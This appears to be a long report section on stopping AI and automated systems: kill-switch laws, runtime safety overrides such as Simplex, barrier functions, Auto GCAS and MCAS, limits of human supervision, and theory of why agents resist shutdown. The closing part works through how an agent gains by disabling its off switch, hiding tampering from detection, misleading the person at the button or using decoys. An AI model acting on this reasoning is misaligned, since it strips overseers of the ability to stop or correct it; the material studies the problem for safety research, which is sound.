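Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop, or to be able to stop. These are the EU's AI Act, two Korean laws, two Chinese regulations, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. Only the EU's law, Vietnam's and one of Korea's cover stopping a system in operation. The other four provide for measures such as suspending a service or revoking a licence to use it. None of the forty covers servers, chips or power supplies, and none provides for a halt in several places at once.

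The survey leaves out laws, such as vehicle codes, that regulate existing activities in which people now use AI. Its count therefore understates how easy it is to stop self-driving cars legally. In Texas, for example, the authorities must suspend, revoke, cancel or restrict a self-driving vehicle's authorisation if the vehicle isn't in safe operational condition.

Once the EU's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act will require providers to build in a stop button or similar procedure. Under Article 26(5), a company that uses such a system must suspend its use if the company has reason to think the system presents a risk. No public authority can press the button, but the European Commission can order the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million,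 whichever is higher.

Vietnam gives the authorities more direct power. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies can also require a suspension or recall. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can call for an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts this would work in a real emergency, because the power is spread across the government and no dedicated organisation supports it.

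The United States has no federal law on stopping AI systems. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion. According to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems.

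According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, if the company offers the system to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it. These companies would have to be able to block users, reduce a system's computing power, disable individual capabilities and shut the system down.

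The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such measures after certain incidents, such as a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, or unintended AI conduct causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The order would have to be proportionate, and the company would carry it out, since the government would have no direct access to its servers. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026).

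The House has referred the bill to a subcommittee. IT Brew reports that a Senate bill announced in September also proposes an "emergency button". California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement earlier in S.B. 1047, but the governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. It would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

### The case for and against a kill-switch law

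Lieu argues that AI companies have no legal duty to keep a way to shut down their own systems, even as those systems start to make financial transactions and control transport. Moran says he wants AI to keep advancing, and that "stewardship means making sure humans keep the capability to control the technology we build" (both quoted in Nairametrics, *AI Kill Switch*, 2026).

Supporters of the bill can also point out that the US government has already forced a company to withdraw a model, Fable, using an export-control order that it never published. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. The bill would at least define the incidents that justify an order and require a proportionate response.

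Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to use such a law quickly enough to deal with a cyber intrusion. He also expects companies to do the minimum the law requires and stop competing on safety. Others doubt that a general shutdown switch is possible. Jason Rebholz of the security company Evoke Security compared the idea to shutting down the internet globally, and told IT Brew that companies should concentrate on the agents they control and keeping other people's agents out.

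The bill might have made little difference in July 2026. Nobody could have ordered OpenAI to stop the intrusion while it was happening, because nobody knew that the agents were OpenAI's. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI didn't offer to customers, so it might also have fallen outside the bill's thresholds. The duty to maintain a means of shutdown could have helped after 19 July if it had led OpenAI to keep a complete list of where its models were running.

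Perez favours a broader law that would require everyone who controls part of an agent's equipment to maintain a way to stop that part, and to agree on a joint plan before the agent goes into use. Emergency orders would have to include reasons and would expire unless the government renewed them. He cites the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in 2008, as a warning about relying on goodwill. Security companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it, but a participant recalled that the group couldn't force anyone to act, "because they'd quit."

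## Overrides by a safety controller or by a person

Shutting a system down stops its useful work as well as the harm. An override replaces only the decisions that would cause harm and then returns control to the system, so much less useful work should be lost. A second controller can do this within milliseconds, and a person can do it in situations that no programmer foresaw.

### A trusted controller behind an untrusted one

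Many automatic overrides follow the Simplex architecture, which *S3A* (2012) describes as "using simplicity to control complexity". *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains its three parts. A high-performance controller normally runs the machine, but it may be too complex to prove safe. A simpler controller, which engineers can verify, keeps the machine out of danger but may do the job badly. A decision module checks each action the first controller proposes, switches to the second if the action might lead to danger, and switches back afterwards.

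The module has to switch before the danger becomes unavoidable. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 mph. It hasn't hit anything yet, but it is certain to. The module therefore works with what *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls recoverable states, from which the simple controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. At each step, the module does the following:

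1. It predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to.
2. If that state is recoverable, it lets the action through.
3. If not, it uses the simple controller's action, which always leads from one recoverable state to another.

A machine that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in one, whatever the first controller proposes. This approach suits goal-directed systems, because the designer doesn't have to foresee their plans. The simple controller can keep the machine moving, for example by flying a fixed-wing aircraft in a circle in clear air.

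Suppose a cart moves towards a wall at up to 2 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s². It needs 2 m to stop from full speed. If the module checks ten times a second, the cart can travel 0.2 m between checks, so the designer might have the simple controller start braking 2.2 m from the wall.

The arrangement protects only against faults in the first controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that if an operating system crash also stops the simple controller or the decision module, the machine is no longer safe. *S3A* puts both on a separate chip, which also protects them from an intruder who takes over the main processor. Hobbs and colleagues add that an override introduces more parts that can fail and more places to attack, so a designer should use a simple controller alone if it can do the job.

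### The smallest change that keeps a machine safe

A Simplex module either accepts an action or replaces it completely, which can make a ride jerky. A control barrier function allows gentler corrections. It is a function *h* of the machine's state that is zero or more when the machine is safe and negative when it isn't. A filter then makes the smallest change to the chosen action that stops *h* from falling too fast. *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) writes this as a choice of the action *u* closest to the desired action u_d:

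minimise ½‖u − u_d‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

In the simplest version, α(h) is a constant α times *h*. The condition lets *h* fall quickly while it is large, only slowly as it approaches zero, and not at all once it reaches zero.

For the cart, let *h* be the remaining distance *d*, and let the filter control the speed *v*. The distance shrinks at the rate *v*, so dh/dt = −v. The condition becomes −v ≥ −αd, or **v ≤ αd**. With α = 0.5 per second and 2 m to go, the filter would reduce a request for 1.5 m/s to 1 m/s and leave a request for 0.8 m/s unchanged.

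A cart that always moves at the permitted speed follows d = d₀e^(−αt), where d₀ is its starting distance. It keeps getting closer to the wall but never reaches it. The constant α sets how much speed the designer gives up for margin. This table is for a cart with a top speed of 2 m/s:

| α (per second) | Starts slowing at | Speed allowed at 0.5 m | Braking needed | Time from 4 m to 0.1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
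| 0.5 | 4 m | 0.25 m/s | 1 m/s² | 7.4 s |
| 1 | 2 m | 0.5 m/s | 2 m/s² | 4.0 s |
| 2 | 1 m | 1.0 m/s | 4 m/s² | 2.7 s |

Hobbs and colleagues describe a laboratory where this works well, the Robotarium, which lets people anywhere submit code to control its small wheeled robots. Checking the code in advance would take too long, so the laboratory treats it as untrusted and uses barrier functions to keep the robots from colliding. Conditions there are unusually good, since a motion-capture system tracks every robot in a 12-by-14-foot arena.

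The same mathematics can restrain a software agent if someone can measure the danger. For an agent that pays suppliers, *h* could be the money left in its budget. With £10,000 left and α = 0.1 per day, it could spend up to £1,000 on the first day and, if it spent all of that, up to £900 on the second. It is much harder to define an *h* that measures whether the agent is misleading a customer.

### Where the guarantee breaks down

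The rule v ≤ αd treats the cart as if it could change speed instantly. If the designer chooses α = 2 but the brakes can slow the cart at only 1 m/s², the cart starts slowing 1 m from the wall and hits it at 1.4 m/s, because the filter requires more braking than the cart can deliver. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where the safety condition conflicts with the limits of the motors, so that no permitted action satisfies both. For certain simple systems, it gives tests that show in advance where a solution always exists.

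A designer can account for braking in *h*. With braking at 1 m/s², the cart can stop in time from any speed up to √(2d), so Hobbs and colleagues use *h* = 2d − v² for a machine approaching an obstacle. The cart can then stay at 2 m/s until it is 2 m from the wall, and it could stop 0.1 m short after about 3 s, compared with 7.4 s for the version with α = 0.5. With a more accurate model of the machine, the controller can recover much of the lost speed and keep the guarantee.

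The guarantee still depends on the accuracy of the model. On a wet floor where the brakes can slow the cart at only 0.4 m/s², even the cart with α = 0.5 hits the wall at 0.9 m/s. The designer can plan for the wet floor by lowering α to 0.2, but then the cart has to start slowing 10 m from the wall on dry days too. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the same difficulty for Simplex modules, which need accurate safety calculations for their guarantees and become overly cautious when those calculations are restrictive. Some designs reduce the caution by using several fallback controllers instead of one.

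A filter also can't respond to something its sensors miss. If a child steps out from behind a shelf, a filter that measures only the distance to the wall won't react, even though its measurement is correct.

As with a geofence, errors in the model or the sensors matter more when the machine is pursuing a goal. A cart that tries to reach the wall as quickly as possible will be at the speed limit whenever the filter is active, so any error immediately reduces the safety margin.

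An agent trained with a filter may also learn to rely on it. A cart could learn to drive at full throttle towards every wall because the filter always slows it down, and it would crash if someone switched the filter off. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents in simulation and tested them with and without such a safety system. They concluded that training with a safety system always carries a risk of dependence.

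But training an agent with a filter can also reduce how often the filter has to override it. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots trained with the same filter they use later learn strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained with a filter can eventually perform as well as one trained to satisfy the safety constraints directly. The proof compares the agent with the best performance possible under those constraints. An unconstrained agent might still do better, so the result is consistent with the action-set argument.

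### Fighter jets that pull themselves out of a dive

One of the most successful overrides is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the US Air Force's F-16 fighters. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and returns control to the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues classify it as a Simplex design in which the pilot is the untrusted controller.

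In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly 9 g, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, shouted at him over the radio to recover. Shapiro reports in *Point of Recovery* that the student had less than four seconds to live when Auto GCAS, the aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system, took over. It pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

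The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system therefore doesn't activate during landing or refuelling, or when a part it depends on has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, reduce the safety buffers for low flying, or turn the system off.

Hobbs and colleagues say that this order was critical to getting pilots to accept the system. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably make pilots turn it off. For much the same reason, German factory workers bypass guards that get in their way.

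Auto GCAS waits until almost the last moment to act so that it doesn't interfere with the pilot. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and pulled up when they became uncomfortable. The researchers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last point at which the aircraft could recover without hitting the ground. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so an activation inside that limit shouldn't annoy anyone. Waiting that long leaves little room for errors in the map or in the aircraft's position. The designers reduced this risk by using a single manoeuvre, which engineers could test thoroughly and pilots already knew.

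According to Shapiro, the system performed 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 test flights without a failure. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots since late 2014, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Neither page is dated, so the counts may differ only because they were updated at different times. Some of these pilots might have recovered without help, although the unconscious student almost certainly would not have. The system is needed because flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024) in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*.

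The override works so well partly because the ground stays where the map shows it, one manoeuvre works nearly everywhere, and a pilot almost never wants to hit the ground. Designing overrides gets harder when an aircraft has several. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and cross a geofence. A system that deals with the most urgent danger first may pull up and cross the geofence.

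### Two crashes caused by an override

Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) shows what can happen when an override interferes and the pilot can't easily defeat it. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push its nose up in some steep manoeuvres. MCAS countered this by tilting the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

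On 29 October 2018, the sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots brought it back up with the switches on their control columns, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. A similar failure on an Ethiopian Airlines flight killed 157 people on 10 March 2019.

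The pilots could have cut power to the motor that moves the tail, and a crew had done so on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. But the manuals hadn't mentioned MCAS, and pulling back on the control column, which stopped automatic tail movements on earlier 737s, didn't stop MCAS. The Ethiopian crew did cut the power, but they then had to move the tail with a hand wheel, which is extremely hard to turn at high speed. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

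Boeing's redesign gives MCAS several of the protections that Auto GCAS already had. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree, acts only once each time the angle gets too steep, and can't push the nose down further than the pilots can correct with the column. Each change makes it more likely that MCAS won't act when it should. That seems a good trade-off for a system that handles a rare manoeuvre, because a false activation can bring the aircraft down.

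### A car that waited a second before braking

Fear of false alarms can also make an override act too late. On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report on the crash in 2019.

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because its designers hadn't allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to work out that she was crossing the car's path.

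The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking because false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason. Even after the delay, it didn't brake fully, since Uber allowed maximum braking only when that would prevent a collision. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Uber had also set Volvo's built-in emergency braking to turn off whenever the software was driving.

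Braking at once would have made the collision much less severe, though it probably would not have prevented it. The car was travelling at about 43 mph (19 m/s) and was roughly 23 m from the pedestrian when the software recognised the emergency. If it had immediately braked at 7 m/s², the highest rate Uber allowed, it would have hit her at about 7 m/s, or 16 mph.

How much a designer should worry about false alarms depends on the harm they do. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS, where a false alarm interrupts a mission, with lift doors, which should reopen whenever someone might be in the way, even if they sometimes reopen needlessly. A car falls somewhere between the two. Braking hard for a plastic bag could cause a rear-end collision, but slowing gently during the one-second delay would have done little harm. Uber removed the delay after the crash.

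### How long a person needs

Uber relied on a person in the driver's seat to correct the software's mistakes. That works only if there is enough time for the person to notice a problem, understand it and act, and then for the machine to respond.

In Tempe, the car was about 110 m from Herzberg when the radar detected her, and it needed about 28 m to stop. An operator who had seen her then would have had a little over four seconds to react, which is enough for an attentive driver. In the dark, though, a person might not have seen her that early. The operator was looking at a phone and looked up only about a second before the impact. She began to steer just before the car hit Herzberg and braked afterwards.

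Even an attentive person may respond too late if the problem is confusing. A 2020 report on the 737 MAX by the transport committee of the US House of Representatives says that Boeing assumed pilots would respond to a false MCAS activation within four seconds. One of its test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. MCAS moved the tail at about 0.27 degrees a second, so it moved it 1.1 degrees in four seconds and reached its limit of 2.5 degrees per activation in a little over nine. In a real failure, pilots also had to deal with several other warnings set off by the same faulty sensor.

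The instructor over Arizona noticed the dive, understood it and acted within seconds, but he could only radio orders to a student who couldn't hear them.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

People also become worse at noticing problems when they watch for a long time. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps and press a key whenever it jumped two steps at once. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that.

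Rare problems are harder to spot even in short tasks. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Improving a machine makes its failures rarer, so the person watching it may miss a larger share of them.

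An automatic aid can make this worse because people stop checking for themselves, a tendency known as automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Students without an aid responded correctly to 97% of the events, while those with a usually reliable aid responded correctly to only 59% of the events the aid missed. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that other instruments contradicted, they followed it about 65% of the time. Trained pilots might do better, but they spend far longer with equipment that almost always works.

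In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate what they can because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to take over when the automation fails. She added that operators get less practice as the automation improves, yet have to handle the hardest situations.

The same thing may happen to someone who approves an AI agent's actions. Suppose the agent asks for approval 200 times a day and one request in a thousand is harmful. The person sees one harmful request in a five-day week, and spending 20 seconds on each request takes them more than an hour a day. If they miss 30% of the harmful requests, as the volunteers missed rare tools, a harmful action gets through about every three weeks. The agent could ask only about irreversible actions or payments above a certain size. The person would then see fewer requests, and a larger share would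 deserve attention, but nobody would check the agent's other actions.

### Policies that assume people can oversee machines

Governments often require human oversight by law without showing that people can provide it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies from around the world on algorithms that help governments make decisions. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that an official be able to overrule the algorithm, and others require the official's involvement to be meaningful, for example by requiring that the official understand how the algorithm works.

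Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. People tend to defer to algorithms when they shouldn't, and when they overrule an algorithm, they often make the decision worse. An official with nominal control also makes a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and may take the blame for its errors. Green proposes requiring an agency to first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case.

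Green's evidence comes largely from decisions such as whether to release a defendant before trial, where officials usually have minutes or days. Overseeing a moving machine is likely to be harder because the person has only seconds. But an obvious physical danger, such as a robot driving towards a staircase, may be easier to recognise than a biased prediction. Green's demand for evidence applies to both kinds of oversight. A company could stage failures without warning and record how often its supervisors step in soon enough.

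### An unpressed button

People may fail to act even when they have plenty of time. The man caught in the escalator near Boston in February 2026 was trapped for more than twenty minutes as his shirt tightened around his throat. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that about 12 people walked past before someone called the emergency number, roughly 18 minutes after he fell. The stop button had a sign on it, and anyone could have pressed it without permission or expertise. Perez notes that two people briefly tried to pull the man free and then moved on, so at least some passersby saw that he needed help.

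They may not have realised that the escalator was hurting him, or that they could stop it. Perez also cites research on recordings of public conflicts, in which at least one bystander stepped in nine times out of ten. That suggests bystanders usually aren't indifferent, although a fight is easier to interpret than a man lying beside an escalator.

On 31 July, the same escalator caught a woman's clothing. According to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026), the person ahead of her pressed the stop button, and she suffered only a hand injury. Publicity about the first accident may have helped, or that person may have been closer to the button. Two incidents are too few to tell which, but they show how much the outcome depends on who is nearby. An escalator that could detect a person lying at the bottom could stop without a bystander's help, but it would also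 stop for some dropped suitcases.

### When the person and the machine disagree

A designer has to decide in advance whose command takes effect when a person and a safety controller disagree. Always giving priority to either one can cause a crash. If MCAS always took priority over the pilots, a faulty sensor could cause it to crash the aircraft. If pilots always had priority over Auto GCAS, a disoriented pilot could override it and fly into the ground. Pilots had the final say on Germanwings Flight 9525 in 2015, when the co-pilot deliberately flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

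Suppose a safety controller and a person disagree 100 times, and the controller is right in 90 of them. Always following the controller gives 10 wrong outcomes, and always following the person gives 90. But if wrongly following the controller does 20 units of harm and wrongly following the person does 1, the total harm is 200 units with the controller and 90 with the person, so the person should prevail. No fixed priority is best in every case, because both the error rates and the harms change with the situation. For example, a sensor failure can cause a controller that is usually right to be wrong every time.

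A rule can do better by using evidence about who is likely to be mistaken. The redesigned MCAS compares its sensors, and Auto GCAS uses the pilot's behaviour. A conscious pilot can interrupt a recovery, but if the pilot is unconscious and does nothing, the system takes over. This works very well for pilots who pass out, but not for those who are conscious but mistaken. Such evidence can also mislead, because two sensors can ice over together and a pilot may have a good reason for not touching the controls.

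The hospital robot doesn't need such a rule, because it can halt whenever either the person or the safety controller signals a stop. If the person misses 30% of dangers and the controller misses 10%, and their errors are independent, both miss 3%. If each also causes a false stop on 1% of trips, the robot stops unnecessarily on about 2%. But a person who has come to trust the controller will tend to miss the same dangers it does, and in the worst case both still miss 10%.

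## Why a goal-directed system may resist its restraints

A person or a safety controller can stop the hospital robot as long as the robot doesn't interfere with its stopping mechanism. A saw or a conveyor belt never interferes with its stopping mechanism. But a goal-directed system tries another route when something blocks its way, and a person with a stop button can block every route at once.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017) sets out Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that almost any task gives a machine a reason to resist its off switch. Even a robot that is indifferent to its own existence has to keep running to finish its work. The computer scientist Stuart Russell put this as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The argument answers people who have claimed that a machine would have no reason to resist unless someone programmed it to preserve itself.

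In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described self-preservation as one of several convergent instrumental goals, meaning goals that help achieve a wide range of final goals. His list also included acquiring resources and keeping one's present goals.

An agent can resist shutdown without feeling fear or wishing to live. Saying that an agent prefers an outcome means only that it acts as if it did, as a chess program acts as if it wants to win. The argument applies only to agents that can predict their own shutdown and do something about it. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero as an example of an agent that can do neither, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people want.

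### What disabling the switch is worth

Suppose that finishing a delivery is worth V to the robot, that someone will shut it down on the way with probability s, and that a shutdown makes the trip worth nothing. If the robot leaves the switch alone, it can expect (1 − s)V. If it disables the switch, which reduces the trip's value by c, it gets V − c. Disabling the switch is better when V − c > (1 − s)V, which simplifies to c < sV.

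If a robot gains 10 units of value by finishing its task, has a 5% chance of being switched off first, and loses 0.1 units by disabling the switch, then leaving the switch alone has an expected value of 9.5, compared with 9.9 for disabling it. Taking a slightly longer route through a corridor where the robot never meets staff would have the same effect as disabling the switch, and a planner that maximises expected value would find that route without representing it as resistance.

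The calculation assumes that disabling the switch always works. If the detour only halves the chance of a shutdown, the gain is 0.25, which is still larger than the loss from taking the detour.

The calculation also assumes that a shutdown would lose all the value of the task. Suppose instead that the robot's goal is for the patient to get the medicine, and that a second robot would finish the job a little later, for a value of 9. A shutdown then loses only 1 unit of value, so avoiding it is worth 0.05, and the robot leaves the switch alone. A designer can therefore weaken the incentive to avoid shutdown by defining the goal as a result that others can also achieve, though this helps only if others are available and the agent expects them to do the job well.

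An agent may resist being shut down if it has come to value running for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how this could happen even to an agent whose designer wants it to shut down. If the agent gets some credit for each step towards shutting down, and treats that credit as its goal, it may keep taking such steps and never shut down.

### Why a fixed penalty stops working

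An obvious remedy is to make tampering expensive. Suppose the designer subtracts a penalty D whenever someone catches the agent tampering, which happens with probability q. Tampering then pays when c + qD < sV, so the penalty has to be at least (sV − c)/q to prevent it. With s and c as before, the smallest penalty that works is:

| Value of the task | Tampering always detected | Detected one time in ten |
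|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 49 |
| 1,000 | 49.9 | 499 |

A penalty of 1 is more than enough for a task worth 10 if detection is certain. It is no longer enough if the task is worth more than 22 or the chance of detection falls below 40%.

The agent may be able to lower its chance of being detected. Suppose a task is worth 100 units of reward and the penalty for tampering is 10. If detection is certain, the agent loses 10.1 units by tampering, which is more than the 5 it gains. If it can cut the chance of detection to 20% by giving up 1 unit to hide what it does, its expected loss falls to 3.1 and tampering is worthwhile again. A designer could set a very large penalty instead, but the agent might then refuse to go near the switch even to help a technician repair it.

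Training the agent to dislike tampering for its own sake would avoid the detection problem, since the dislike would apply whether or not anyone noticed the tampering. Thornley doubts that developers could rely on this. If they punish an agent for blocking a button, it might learn to avoid only that method, and still mislead the person at the button, build a decoy or get another agent to do the blocking. The dislike might also be strong enough for every situation in training but too weak when a much bigger opportunity comes later, as in the first column of the table, except that here the penalty is the agent's own dislike.

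### Agents with more than one goal

David Thorstad, a philosopher sceptical of many arguments about AI catastrophe, objects to an earlier step in the argument. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) points out that the usual argument shows only that survival helps with some goal. An agent may have several goals, and one of them may be to respect what people want. We can't infer how it will behave without knowing what its goals are and how much weight each one has.

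In the calculation, respect for people adds a penalty R for resisting them, so the agent resists only if sV > c + R. For the delivery worth 10, an R of 0.4 is enough to keep the agent from resisting. Respect for people is broader than a dislike of tampering with buttons, so it should also discourage the agent from using decoys and misleading arguments.

Defenders can reply that R still has to keep up with V, and that nobody knows how to measure R. Thornley notes that even the engineers who oversee training understand little of what goes on inside the resulting systems. This seems a fair answer to anyone who is confident that R is large, but it doesn't show that R is small. The simple argument establishes a consideration on one side, and Thorstad is right that it doesn't account for what might outweigh it.

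### How many goals favour staying on

If nobody knows exactly which goals an agent has, it would help to know what share of possible goals favour avoiding shutdown. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues modelled an agent that moves forever between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each, with later rewards counting for less. They proved that for most ways of assigning rewards to states, the best policy keeps options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown.

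The proof relies on symmetry. Suppose shutting down leads to one final state, while an agent that stays on can settle in any of three others. If the agent is very patient, only the reward in its final state matters. Take any assignment of rewards that favours shutdown, such as 9 for the shutdown state and 2, 4 and 6 for the others. Swapping the 9 with any of the other three numbers gives an assignment that favours staying on. So if every shuffling of the rewards is equally likely, the agent shuts down in a quarter of cases. With n other states, the share is 1/(n + 1).

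Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, extends the idea to agents with any ranking of final outcomes. A destroyed agent's only option is to do nothing, while a surviving agent has that option and usually many more. Shutdown therefore removes all of the agent's options but one, so the inequality behind the trade-off between freedom and restraint also applies to the agent's own ranking.

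Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose the larger set of options. If the larger set lets the agent improve on every option in the smaller one, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will accept some risk to get it.

Few real choices simply add options, though. An agent that disables its switch may lose the trust of its operators, and with it the chance to do other work. Tarsney shows that when each choice opens some possibilities and closes others, there may be no way to say which one most agents would prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and the agent can do one of two things:

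- rule out one outcome, which leaves a 1/3 chance of each of the others
- raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, which leaves a 1/6 chance of each of the others

An agent that finds one of four outcomes terrible and the other three perfect should rule out the terrible one, while an agent that wants only one of the four should make that one more likely. Neither option gives an agent more power in a sense that would predict its choice when its goals are unknown.

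### Gallow's objection

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow separates what would be valuable to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, sV measures what a disabled switch is worth to an agent, but whether the agent will disable the switch depends on how that value compares with the costs. Gallow also rejects the reply that a superintelligent agent's costs would be low. A cost is something the agent doesn't want, so claiming to know the agent's costs means claiming to know its goals.

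He then imagines an agent with desires drawn at random from all possible desires, including desires about its own actions. In a single choice between two actions, such an agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. For example, it might like or dislike disabling switches for its own sake, and these two possibilities cancel out.

Gallow does find that, under certain assumptions, the agent is biased towards actions that leave less to chance. In choices that unfold over several steps, it is also biased towards actions that allow more choices later, and often towards keeping its present desires. Suppose it can either keep its desires and then choose between a and b, or change them and end up with a. Two of the three possible results require keeping its desires. If each result is equally likely to be the one it ranks highest, it keeps its desires two times in three.

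A system biased towards keeping its desires may resist shutdown, because people may want to stop it in order to change its goals. But Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

A preference for more choices can also lead an agent to risk its survival. In Gallow's example, an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. With a limit of ten rounds, the agent has eleven possible plans, because it can take the safe option in any one of the ten rounds or never take it. Only one plan avoids roulette entirely, so an agent equally likely to adopt any of them would have a ten-in-eleven chance of playing roulette in the first round.

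*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that the case for resistance doesn't depend on assuming that goals are chosen at random. If a goal takes time to achieve, an earlier shutdown reduces how much of it the agent achieves, whatever share of other goals would favour staying on. The paper concedes that this argument shows an incentive to resist but doesn't predict what the agent will do.

That reply fits the agents people build, since a company that wants its suppliers paid chooses its agent's goal deliberately. But it also means that counting goals can't predict resistance. The size of the incentive to resist then depends on the particular agent's task, its chance of being stopped and the downsides it faces.

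### What training leaves open

Developers choose an agent's training, but the training may not settle what the agent does in situations it never met there. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár studied this gap in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), which Thorstad explains as follows:

1. During training, the agent visits some states and not others. It learns a reward function, a rule that scores each state, and acts to maximise the score.
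2. Many reward functions lead to perfect behaviour in the states it visited. They can differ completely about the rest, and the model treats each of them as equally likely.
3. The agent then reaches a new state, where it can shut down or move on to other unfamiliar states. Some of these are recurrent, meaning that the agent can always get back to them.
4. Take any reward function under which shutting down is best, and swap the shutdown state's reward with that of a recurrent state. If the agent is patient enough, shutting down is no longer best.

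As in Turner's case, each reward function that favours shutdown has one partner for every recurrent state, and none of these partners favours shutdown. With three recurrent states, the agent shuts down under at most a quarter of the reward functions, and this share approaches zero as the number of recurrent states grows.

The agent has to be patient because a recurrent state may take many steps to reach. Let γ be the value of a reward one step from now as a fraction of its value today. At γ = 0.99, a reward of one unit per step forever is worth 100, and delaying it by five steps lowers its value only to about 95. At γ = 0.5, the same delay lowers its value from 2 to about 0.06, so the agent would have little reason to pursue it.

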